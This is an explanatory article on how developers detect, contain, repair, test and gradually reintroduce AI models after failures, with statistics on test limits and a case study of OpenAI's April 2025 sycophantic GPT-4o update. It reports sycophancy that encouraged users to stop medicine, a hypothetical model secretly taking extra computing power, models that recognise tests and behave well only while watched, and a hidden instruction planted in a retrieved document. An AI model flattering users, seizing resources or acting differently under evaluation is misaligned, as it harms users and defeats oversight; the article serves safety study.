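# Testing and gradual reintroduction of retrained AI models after detected failures

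## What happens between a detected failure and a model's return

After release, an AI model may behave badly in ways its developer missed, such as insulting users, stating false rules as fact or taking unauthorised actions. The developer can then withdraw or restrict the model, change it, test the changed version and gradually return it to use. Computer security teams have long used this kind of cycle, which they call incident response, to handle break-ins and breakdowns, and since 2023 several organisations have adapted it to AI. The cycle starts with a detected failure, which is unwanted behaviour that someone has observed, in service or in testing, and traced to the model. The testing step is especially important because the developer has to judge from a limited set of results how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has seen yet.

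Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed again when it returned to Twitter in March 2016. Tay posted in the manner of a teenage girl and learned from the people who talked to it. Some of them set out to teach it abuse, and Microsoft suspended the account after Tay denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler. Tay returned about a week later, on 30 March. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reported that it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, and also posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, before the account went private. Microsoft said in a statement that it had activated Tay by accident during testing, while it was still making adjustments (*Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter*, The Star, 2016). Microsoft had not kept the test separate from the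 live service. The second failure was also very different from the first, and even a long list of abusive test prompts would probably not have revealed that the bot could get stuck in a loop.

### The cycle in order

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) describe a life cycle for handling incidents in computer systems in general, made up of detecting, responding and recovering, with lessons fed back at every point. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, notes that recovery once took a day or two but now often takes weeks or months. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) keeps the standard life cycle for AI and adds measures specific to models, such as retraining.

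In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a customer assistant on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies. The assistant starts telling customers that they can return opened headphones within ninety days, although the shop has no such rule.

The shop may learn of the failure from a complaint, from software that scans the assistant's replies, or from a newspaper. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, add regular re-testing of the released model and reports from outside researchers, and recommend that someone sort real incidents from false alarms before the response begins. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises logging every prompt and reply together with the model version, the documents retrieved and the tools called. A model generally does not produce the same output twice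 from the same input, so a team that kept no raw output may never reconstruct what happened.

Containment limits the damage before anyone knows the cause. O'Brien and colleagues list several options: blocking particular users, capping how often the model may answer, removing a feature, banning some uses, and shutting the model down entirely. The shop might send every refund question to its staff and leave the assistant running for the rest. Or it might use a rollback, which replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. All of these measures require the developer to control access to the model, which it can't do once anyone can download a copy. The Coalition for Secure AI advises copying the model and its records before containment, since a hasty reset can destroy the evidence.

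The team then has to find the source of the fault, which is often the weak step with AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives a fictional example similar to the shop's, in which a call-centre assistant starts saying that all returns are free. The companies that built and adapted the model find nothing wrong on their side, nobody identifies the cause, and management sends the project back to trial. The cause was an instruction that someone had hidden in a question-and-answer document the assistant consulted. Retraining the model on correct answers would have left that document in place.

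After repairing the model, the developer tests it. O'Brien and colleagues want this testing to establish that the failure is gone and that the repair has not caused new ones. Engineers call it a regression when something that worked before a change is worse after it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack, along with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Many of the tests at this stage are incident-derived, which means the developer builds them from a failure that has already happened.

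O'Brien and colleagues propose that a model that passes testing should still need formal authorisation to return, ideally with outside auditors taking part. They would set an extremely high bar for any model that has shown it can fail catastrophically, and if no repair lasts, they would retire the model. They also warn that a service contract promising a minimum uptime can pressure a developer to bring back a dangerous model, so they advise writing exceptions into such contracts beforehand.

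The Coalition for Secure AI recommends returning the model gradually, with closer monitoring than usual and approval from the organisation's leadership at key points. A staged return increases the model's exposure in steps, each with a condition for advancing and one for going back. One possible step is shadow running, in which the new version processes live inputs but its outputs have no effect. For example, the shop's staff answer customers while the repaired assistant drafts replies that no customer sees. Another possible step is a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users before the rest. Monitoring continues after full return because the model then receives far more inputs than it did in any test.

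### Four kinds of repair

Developers usually patch ordinary software after a failure. For applications built on language models, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists retraining the model, rolling it back, and filtering queries and replies among the possible responses. People call all of these "fixes", along with changes to the model's instructions, although they act on different parts of the system.

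| Repair | What changes | What stays as it was | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output | Instructions, filters, tools, and the documents the model consults | The failure, and everything else the model does, since the same weights serve every task |
| Rollback | The whole model, back to an older version | The cause of the failure in the newer version, and the older version's own faults | The older version with today's instructions, tools and documents |
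| New standing instructions | The text that the developer places before every conversation | The weights, and with them the model's underlying tendency | Long conversations, users who argue against the instruction, other tasks under the same text |
| Outside filter or monitor | Which outputs reach the user or take effect | The model, which goes on producing the same outputs | What the filter misses, what it blocks wrongly, and any route around it |

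Rollback may restore a model with the same fault, even though it looks the safest of these options, because an older model often shares training data and methods with its successor. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company discovers that its model has been secretly taking extra computing power. The company shuts the model down and restores no earlier version until it has checked whether those versions could do the same.

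New instructions are quick and inexpensive to add, but their effect can fade. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The shop's assistant may obey "quote refund rules only from the policy page" in a one-question test but stop following it forty messages into a dispute about a coat.

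A filter, by contrast, can miss a reworded claim. If it searches for "ninety days", it will let "three months" through. A later version of the model may phrase the same false claim in a new way, so the filter has to be tested again after any change to the model.

Developers often combine repairs. OpenAI retrained a long-running model and added a monitor before it restored access in 2026. A good result for combined repairs does not show which one produced it. If the shop's filter catches nineteen of twenty false rules, the retraining may have achieved nothing, in which case a customer who reaches the model without the filter will get the old behaviour. The shop therefore has to test the model with the filter off as well as on. The call centre would need to remove a hidden instruction from a document, which none of the four repairs does. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the removal of bad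 data as a separate remedy.

### Fixed tests and open-ended inputs

Whatever the repair, the developer will usually test it on a fixed probe set, a list of inputs that it chooses in advance and reruns on each new version. The shop might keep two hundred customer questions with known right answers. Because every version gets the same test, the list exposes regressions, and it is the easiest way to check whether the original question still triggers the original failure. In service, the model receives open-ended inputs from users, tools and its surroundings, which nobody can list in advance. These differ from the probe set in six ways.

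The most obvious limit of a test is its size. Two hundred questions may cover headphones and coats but not a gift that was bought abroad with a voucher and half of which the customer has lost. Even if the questions were a fair sample of what customers ask, passing all of them would give only limited statistical evidence about how the model handles the rest.

The developer has also read every question on its own list, and it may have trained the model on some of them or used the scores to choose between two candidate repairs. A held-out test avoids this because it plays no part in training the model or in choosing how to train it. Customers' requests, unlike the listed questions, will be new to the developer. For example, a customer might paste in an angry letter from a bank and ask the model to answer it.

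A fixed list of test prompts doesn't adapt to the model's replies as people do. If the assistant refuses a customer's request, the customer may reword it four times, claim to be the manager's brother, and post the wording that worked on a bargain-hunters' forum for others to copy. Tay's first failure happened in much the same way, when users worked together to provoke it.

Tests can also miss failures that arise during long tasks. Most test questions take one reply, whereas an assistant with access to the shop's accounts may spend hours processing return requests. If it mistakes an exception for a rule in the morning, it may still be issuing wrong refunds that afternoon. OpenAI found that its existing tests had missed failures of a model built for long tasks, and concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

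Fixed lists of test questions also become outdated. Questions that the shop wrote in June don't cover Christmas presents or products from the autumn range. The Coalition for Secure AI uses the term "model drift" for a decline in a model's accuracy as the data it receives change over time. This can happen without any change to the model, and its score on the June questions may stay the same.

Finally, test questions tend to be easy to recognise. They are spelled correctly and use placeholder details such as order number 12345, while a real customer may type half a sentence and forget to mention what she bought. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, whether or not its output shows this. O'Brien and colleagues already raised the possibility in 2023 that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave as the testers wanted until it was over.

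Developers know of these gaps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, judge that most safety tests before release cover too little, do not represent real use and are generally recognisable as tests. Their method, developed at OpenAI, takes conversations from an earlier model's deployment, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each and has the new model write the next reply. This is a form of replay test, which runs a new version, or new safeguards, on recorded situations from real use. It brings the test much closer to what customers write. However, the recordings are finite and come from the past, and the customers in them were talking to the old model and cannot react to the new one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to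 targeted tests and red-teaming.

### Narrow and general repair

Suppose the shop's developer collects twenty questions on which the assistant invented refund rules, writes the correct answers and retrains the model on them. The new version gets all twenty right and handles reworded versions too. It goes back into service, and within a week it tells a customer that her kettle has a five-year warranty, which the shop doesn't offer.

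The developer has made a narrow repair, meaning that the retraining removed the failure on the tested inputs and close variants but not elsewhere. A general repair would have removed it everywhere. Both would give the same results on the twenty questions. Training adjusts the weights to produce good answers on the examples, and more than one change can do that. The model may have learned to recite the real policy whenever refunds come up, or it may have learned not to state any rule that it cannot find in the shop's documents. Either would earn a perfect score. If the right answer to all twenty happened to be "no", a model that now refuses every refund would also earn a perfect score, even though refusing customers with valid claims is a regression.

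The developer can tell these outcomes apart only by asking questions that are less like the ones used in retraining. It could ask about warranties, delivery dates or loyalty points, as long as it kept those questions out of the training, and it could include refund claims that the shop should grant.

Tests built from the incident are still useful. OpenAI reports that when its model improved on tests drawn from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in production. This is some evidence that such a repair can improve behavior beyond the examples it was based on. However, OpenAI gives no figures, and it changed its monitoring and user controls during the same overhaul, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from retraining.

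How widely the new questions should range depends on how the developer defines the failure. "Wrong about refunds", "makes up shop rules" and "states things it has not checked" all describe the reply about the headphones, but each calls for a wider set of tests than the one before. A developer who settles on "wrong about refunds" will write refund examples for the training and refund questions for the test, and won't anticipate the problem with the kettle.

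## What a clean pass on a fixed test can show

When a retrained model passes a long test with no failures, its developer will still want to know how often it could fail in service. This question has an exact answer if every test input is an independent random draw from the inputs that users will send. Few tests of retrained models come close to meeting that condition, so the developer should treat the answer as the strongest conclusion a clean result could support.

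### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the model's failure rate, meaning the chance that it fails on a random input. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a high failure rate would very rarely get through a long test without failing. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

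p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 tests, this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table shows the limit applied to a large public chatbot that handles 10 million requests a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | about 149,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30,000 |
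| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 10 |

A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with 30,000 failures a day. That many may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy sentences, but not if they are instructions for making a poison. The expression (1 − p)^n also gives the chance that one stage of a gradual reintroduction will have no failures.

The limit isn't an estimate of the failure rate, because a clean run of 1,000 tests would be unsurprising whether the true rate was zero or one in 5,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes tests of a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that had extra training in writing code to compare two secret tokens. The code should always take the same time to run, because otherwise an attacker can learn about the secret by timing it. The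 model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test instead. In 2,000 attempts each, the original model and the retrained one typically produced no failures. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts in total to establish that retraining had made the failure rarer. With a failure this rare, a developer could run 2,000 tests after a repair that had no effect and still see no failures.

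### How a fixed probe set breaks the assumptions

The bound holds only if the tests are independent and each kind of input appears in the test as often as it does in real use. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats both conditions as standard assumptions when assessing safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. A fixed probe set usually meets neither condition.

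The online shop's two hundred questions may be forty rewordings of each of five situations. If the assistant treats all forty rewordings of a situation alike, the developer has in effect run five tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 45% instead of 1.5%.

A separate problem arises when the list leaves out some kinds of real requests. Suppose 2% of real requests concern gifts and the assistant gets half of those wrong, but the list has no questions about gifts. Those errors alone make the assistant fail on 1% of all requests, even if it passes every question on the list. Adding more questions of the same kinds would lower the calculated limit without making it more accurate.

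Most tests also take only one reply to each question. Because a model's replies vary, it can answer the same question well a thousand times and badly the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, without using tricks to get round the training. With a single reply to each request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies to each, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged which replies were harmful, and with so many replies even very rare errors by the judge would add to the count. Still, the comparison suggests that a single clean reply is weak evidence of how a model will answer even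 that same question again. Ordinary rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

Finally, the test has to recognise failures. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it detects. The forum post *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. If the test never raises a false alarm, the true failure rate is 5% at 60% sensitivity and about 3% at 99%. Sensitivity also affects the limit after 1,000 clean tests, which is 0.5% instead of 0.3% at 60% sensitivity.

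### Telling a narrow repair from a general one

A developer who has just repaired a model also wants to know which kind of repair it has made. Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change the developer's view. The rule multiplies the odds before the test by how likely the result would be after one kind of repair, divided by how likely it would be after the other.

Suppose the shop's developer considers a general repair and a narrow one equally likely, then reruns the twenty refund questions it used in retraining. Either kind of repair would pass these 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99/0.99, or 1, and the odds after a pass are still even. Running the same questions a hundred more times wouldn't change them.

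The developer then tests the model on a fresh set of questions, about warranties and delivery dates, that it kept out of the training. Suppose that a model with a general repair would pass this set 95% of the time and one with a narrow repair 30% of the time. The ratio is now 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and a pass raises the probability of a general repair from 50% to 76%. A failure would have been stronger evidence, because a model with a narrow repair fails the set 70% of the time and one with a general repair only 5%. The probability of a general repair would have dropped to about 7%.

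These figures are invented, but Anthropic has measured real cases of narrow repair when retraining its models against blackmail and other misconduct. The result for the old questions would be the same if both kinds of repair passed them 80% of the time instead of 99%.

Passing another fresh set would raise the 76% to 91% if the result were independent of the earlier one, but it usually isn't. A model whose narrow repair happens to cover warranties as well as refunds will probably pass any number of warranty questions. The developer would learn more from questions about another topic, such as loyalty points.

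The starting odds also matter. If experience suggests that only one repair in five is general, passing the fresh set raises the probability that a repair is general to 44%, so the repair is still more likely to be narrow.

### Selecting with a test and training on it

Developers often retrain a model several times, with different data or settings, and keep a candidate that passes. Suppose 80 out of 100 candidates are bad, good candidates always pass the test, and bad ones pass 10% of the time. All 20 good candidates pass, along with 8 of the bad ones. If the developer picks one of these 28 at random, there is a 29% chance that it is bad, compared with 80% before the test.

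The developer could instead include the test in training and reward the model for passing. If this teaches every bad candidate to pass, all 100 pass and the chance of picking a bad one is back to 80%, even though the test and the perfect score are the same as before.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Macdermott, 2025) compares two ways of using a test for misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers did not intend. In its example, 90% of models are misaligned, and the test is right about 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. A developer that discards failing models and starts again until one passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model. A developer that trains on the test probably has only the original 10% chance. The argument depends on the assumption that any misaligned model that fails could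 pass, while still misaligned, after a small change to its weights, and that training is very effective at finding such changes.

He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but a poster announcing the sentence and the prize will probably attract someone who has looked up the translation.

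Macdermott accepts that selection does little when good models are very rare or the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. He also notes that developers use the scores of earlier candidates to decide what to try next, so their choices aren't really random and the process is a step closer to training on the test.

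*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, disputes the claim that developers should always keep such a test out of training. Training on a test makes it less informative but may also produce more good models. If training on the test in the earlier example cut the share of bad candidates from 80% to 20%, and every candidate then passed, the developer would have a 20% chance of picking a bad one, which is lower than the 29% from selection. Whether training has this effect depends on the model and the test, and the reply gives no measurements. It shows that the 80% result follows from an assumption that training on the test improves only the score.

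The same reply also objects that the candidates aren't independent, which seems especially important for repairs. A developer's candidates usually start from the same model and use similar data and methods, so they may all be bad for the same reason. In the example, a method that never produces a good candidate will still produce a passing one about once in ten attempts. Ten rejections in a row would happen about 35% of the time if the method never works, but only about 4% of the time if it works one time in five. If the eleventh candidate passes, the developer should take the ten rejections into account before trusting it. Someone who sees only the final score can't do that, so a developer that reports a pass should also report how many candidates it rejected.

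### Reusing held-out data

A held-out test loses some of its value each time the developer uses the result to decide what to do next. Suppose a developer tests twenty candidate models on the same hundred held-out questions. None of them trained on those questions, and each would answer 90% of customers' questions correctly. Some will score higher than others by chance, and the best will typically score about 95%. If the developer keeps that one and reports its score, it reports an improvement that doesn't exist.

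*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) studies this problem for data analysis in general. Standard statistical guarantees assume that analysts check each result on fresh data, but in practice they reuse the same data, and their later choices depend on what they have already seen in it.

Their remedy limits how much each answer reveals about the held-out data. The analyst sends a question to a program that computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers roughly agree, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer plus a little random noise. The analyst can then ask many more questions before the held-out set stops being a reliable check. The method grew out of differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing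 statistics without exposing any one person's data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers an alternative for a wider range of hypotheses, which an analyst forms on one part of the data and confirms on another.

These methods protect against overfitting, the mistake of fitting a choice to chance features of one dataset, but they don't stop a test from becoming outdated.

### How much of the old record carries over

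A developer may want to treat the old model's record as evidence that the new one is reliable. The old model might have served customers for a year with few failures, and the new version is the same model with a known fault removed. Littlewood and colleagues examine how much the old system's record can support this argument when an operator replaces a software system with one it thinks is better.

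The method measures reliability as the probability that a system fails on a random demand, such as a signal to shut down a reactor. The assessor has some degree of confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. The method considers every set of beliefs that fits what the assessor can justify and uses the one that gives the highest expected probability of failure.

Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands, and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst case is that the new system fails as often as the old one if the assessor is right, and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The expected failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's 10% doubt about the repair.

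Clean tests of the new system soon reduce the worst-case expected failure rate, because a system that failed every time could not pass them. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case rate falls to 0.5% after 10 clean tests and to 0.104% after 1,000. It then stays just above 0.1%, however many more tests the new system passes, because the assessor's beliefs still allow that the new system is only as good as the old one and may fail once in 1,000 demands.

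The assessor can get below this floor by justifying a belief that the old system's failure rate may have been far below one in 1,000, or even zero. A developer that withdrew a model for a failure can hardly believe the model's failure rate was zero. The developer may still know enough about the old rate to justify a lower floor, but it would need a detailed record of the old model's performance.

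Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to start from the old system's record and update it with the new system's clean tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The repair may have turned a very bad system into a mediocre one, which passes more tests and so takes longer to expose. In one of their examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 clean tests is about 26 failures per million demands, while starting from the old record would give about 9.

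One suggestion for bug fixes is that an assessor could use 50% as a cautious level of confidence that a fix has left the software no worse, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. This draws on experience with ordinary software. Retraining changes weights that the model uses for every task, so a developer would need separate evidence that retraining usually leaves a model no worse overall.

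*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines "proven-in-use" and similar claims, which often come up when regulators license critical systems. Its results assume that the old and new systems do the same job in the same surroundings. The authors believe the mathematics applies equally to an unchanged system in a new setting. Engineers reused a guidance component from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it. Rolling back to an older model carries a similar risk.

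### Forecasting rare behaviours

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none had occurred. Even if every reply to a question so far has been good, there may be a small chance that the next will be bad. Their method uses this chance, which they call the question's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by sampling many replies, or calculate the probability of one particular reply directly from the model.

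The method takes the ten test questions with the highest elicitation probabilities and converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very rare events, suggests that for the riskiest questions this score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions asked. The researchers fit a line to the ten scores and extend it, so they can use 1,000 test questions to estimate how risky the worst of 100,000 would be.

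They tested this mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used a sample of 900 requests to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate even if the true figure were 0.1% or 10%.

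The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten questions happen to score highest. The researchers never predicted more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, but going from 1,000 tests to the 10 million requests a chatbot receives in a day takes four. They expect the line to continue further but didn't check. Most importantly, they drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source. They did not study users who change their approach after a refusal or bring the model a new kind of task. The method therefore helps with the limited size of a test but not with the difference between a fixed set of test questions and open-ended inputs.

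Researchers in 2026 have mostly tried to make the estimates with less computation. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful replies more often, then sample replies from it. They weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the copy. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also used the results to forecast average and worst-case harm on questions outside the test.

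Importance sampling can go badly wrong if the altered copy rarely produces some of the failures that the original is prone to, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. The few examples of those failures that do turn up get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and spend more of the effort on partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

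*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model instead. It randomly splits the training tasks into a small set and a much larger one that represents real use, then trains the model so that its results on the small set predict the worst case on the large one well. A developer would still need to check the forecast on new tasks, because the training rewards accurate forecasts on the original ones.

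The method of Reichherzer and colleagues suits retrained models particularly well. They compare the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to each possible next word, then push the retrained model back towards the original and beyond it until the failure becomes common. They measure the failure rate there and work backwards to the rate in the retrained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. With about 1,000 labelled replies and some unlabelled ones, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. The method requires access to both versions of the model and their full word probabilities, which the developer has but outside testers of a closed model generally don't. It also works only for a failure the developer has already defined, on prompts the developer has supplied. The shop could use it to estimate how often the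 assistant still invents a refund rule for headphones, but the shop itself would have to think of asking about the kettle's warranty.

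## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which OpenAI calls sycophancy. The update had passed the company's checks, including a trial with real users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. It explained the failure briefly on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

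OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Other changes included more recent data and a different use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

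### Five days from rollout to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote, and one person said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about being hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

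Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, as a stopgap. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

The previous version had already been used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week, so OpenAI knew a good deal about how it behaved on open-ended inputs. For a newly retrained version, OpenAI would have had only test results, and the April update's test results had looked good too.

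The restored version's earlier track record didn't fully apply after the rollback, because OpenAI also adjusted its system prompt. That version had also shown some sycophancy, so the rollback probably returned users to a milder form of the same fault. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

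### Why the checks did not stop the update

OpenAI first ran offline tests, which use fixed probe sets, on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used in the release decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process did not yet include their work.

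OpenAI had thought of flattery as a possible failure but did not measure it, whereas the online shop with the invented kettle warranty had not thought of the question it needed to test. Adding more prompts to the offline tests would not have helped unless someone also scored the answers for flattery. With such a score, even ordinary requests for advice might have revealed the problem.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to help with something harmful, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Someone who wants encouragement to stop taking a medicine isn't malicious, so most of these tests weren't designed for that case. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (inventing false facts), but used them mainly to track progress over time.

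OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their results with those of users who still have the old one. Like a canary release, it limits how many people a bad version can reach, and it tests the model on open-ended inputs. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

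Users may have liked the update because it flattered them. In a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026, 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. If users prefer the faulty version, a larger A/B test will only show that preference more clearly.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used such ratings in the A/B test to help decide whether to release it. Although the requests in the test were new, a high score could mean either that the model had become more helpful or that it had learned what earns a thumbs-up.

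A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that supports a rash decision, then regret the decision a month later. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Average ratings can also hide rare harm. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned a decision like stopping a medicine, the average would barely change even if every one of those users gave a thumbs-down.

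The last check came from expert testers, who talk to each new version and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. Some of them said the update felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though it had done well in both the offline tests and the A/B test. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison said on his blog that he thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

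That is easier to see afterwards. The testers' complaint was vague, and one case can't show how often such complaints turn out to be false alarms. But OpenAI could have used the method from the previous section to weigh the complaint alongside the A/B results. Suppose that an update is equally likely to be sound or sycophantic, and that users would prefer a sound update to the old version 80% of the time and a sycophantic one 90% of the time. A good A/B result then raises the probability of sycophancy from 50% to 53%. Suppose also that testers express unease about 20% of sound updates and 60% of sycophantic ones. If the two results are independent, the testers' unease raises the probability to 77%. These figures are invented, but a vague complaint can outweigh a precise measurement whenever the measurement would be similar for good and bad updates.

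### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural faults, including deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of indirect measurements or people's impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new version in an "alpha" phase before release. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

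The new sycophancy tests are based on this failure and should help to catch a repeat. They would do little to catch a different fault that nobody has yet tried to measure, so the commitment to act on testers' impressions is probably the more important change for future releases. That commitment is also harder for outsiders to check, since they rarely learn of a tester's doubts unless something has gone wrong. The alpha phase could help if volunteers describe what they notice in their own words. If OpenAI only counts how many of them like the new version, it will have the same problem as before.

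### Sycophancy scores for GPT-5

OpenAI needed hours to introduce a new system prompt and about a day to roll back the update, but more than three months to produce a retrained successor, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, reports the results of the model's safety tests and notes that changing a system prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does. OpenAI therefore scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

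OpenAI measured the result in two ways. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a sycophantic answer. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, about 64% lower, and a slower version that reasons before it answers scored 0.040.

The second measurement came from early A/B tests of the main model in ChatGPT, in which OpenAI measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of answers. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI described these results as preliminary and reported only the relative reductions, not how often either model was sycophantic.

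Sycophancy thus fell at least as much in real use as on the fixed test. This is some evidence that the repair was general, mainly for common kinds of conversation, because users in the A/B tests wrote their own messages. OpenAI said that emotional dependency on the model was particularly hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. A random sample would contain few examples. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, apparently not with the April update it had withdrawn, so the results don't show how much less sycophantic GPT-5 was than that update.

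GPT-5 also regressed on some tests. The main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content to be of low severity. It also did worse on tests of whether a model puts its developer's instructions ahead of a user's. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so these results don't show that the training against sycophancy caused the regressions.

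### User approval as a reward

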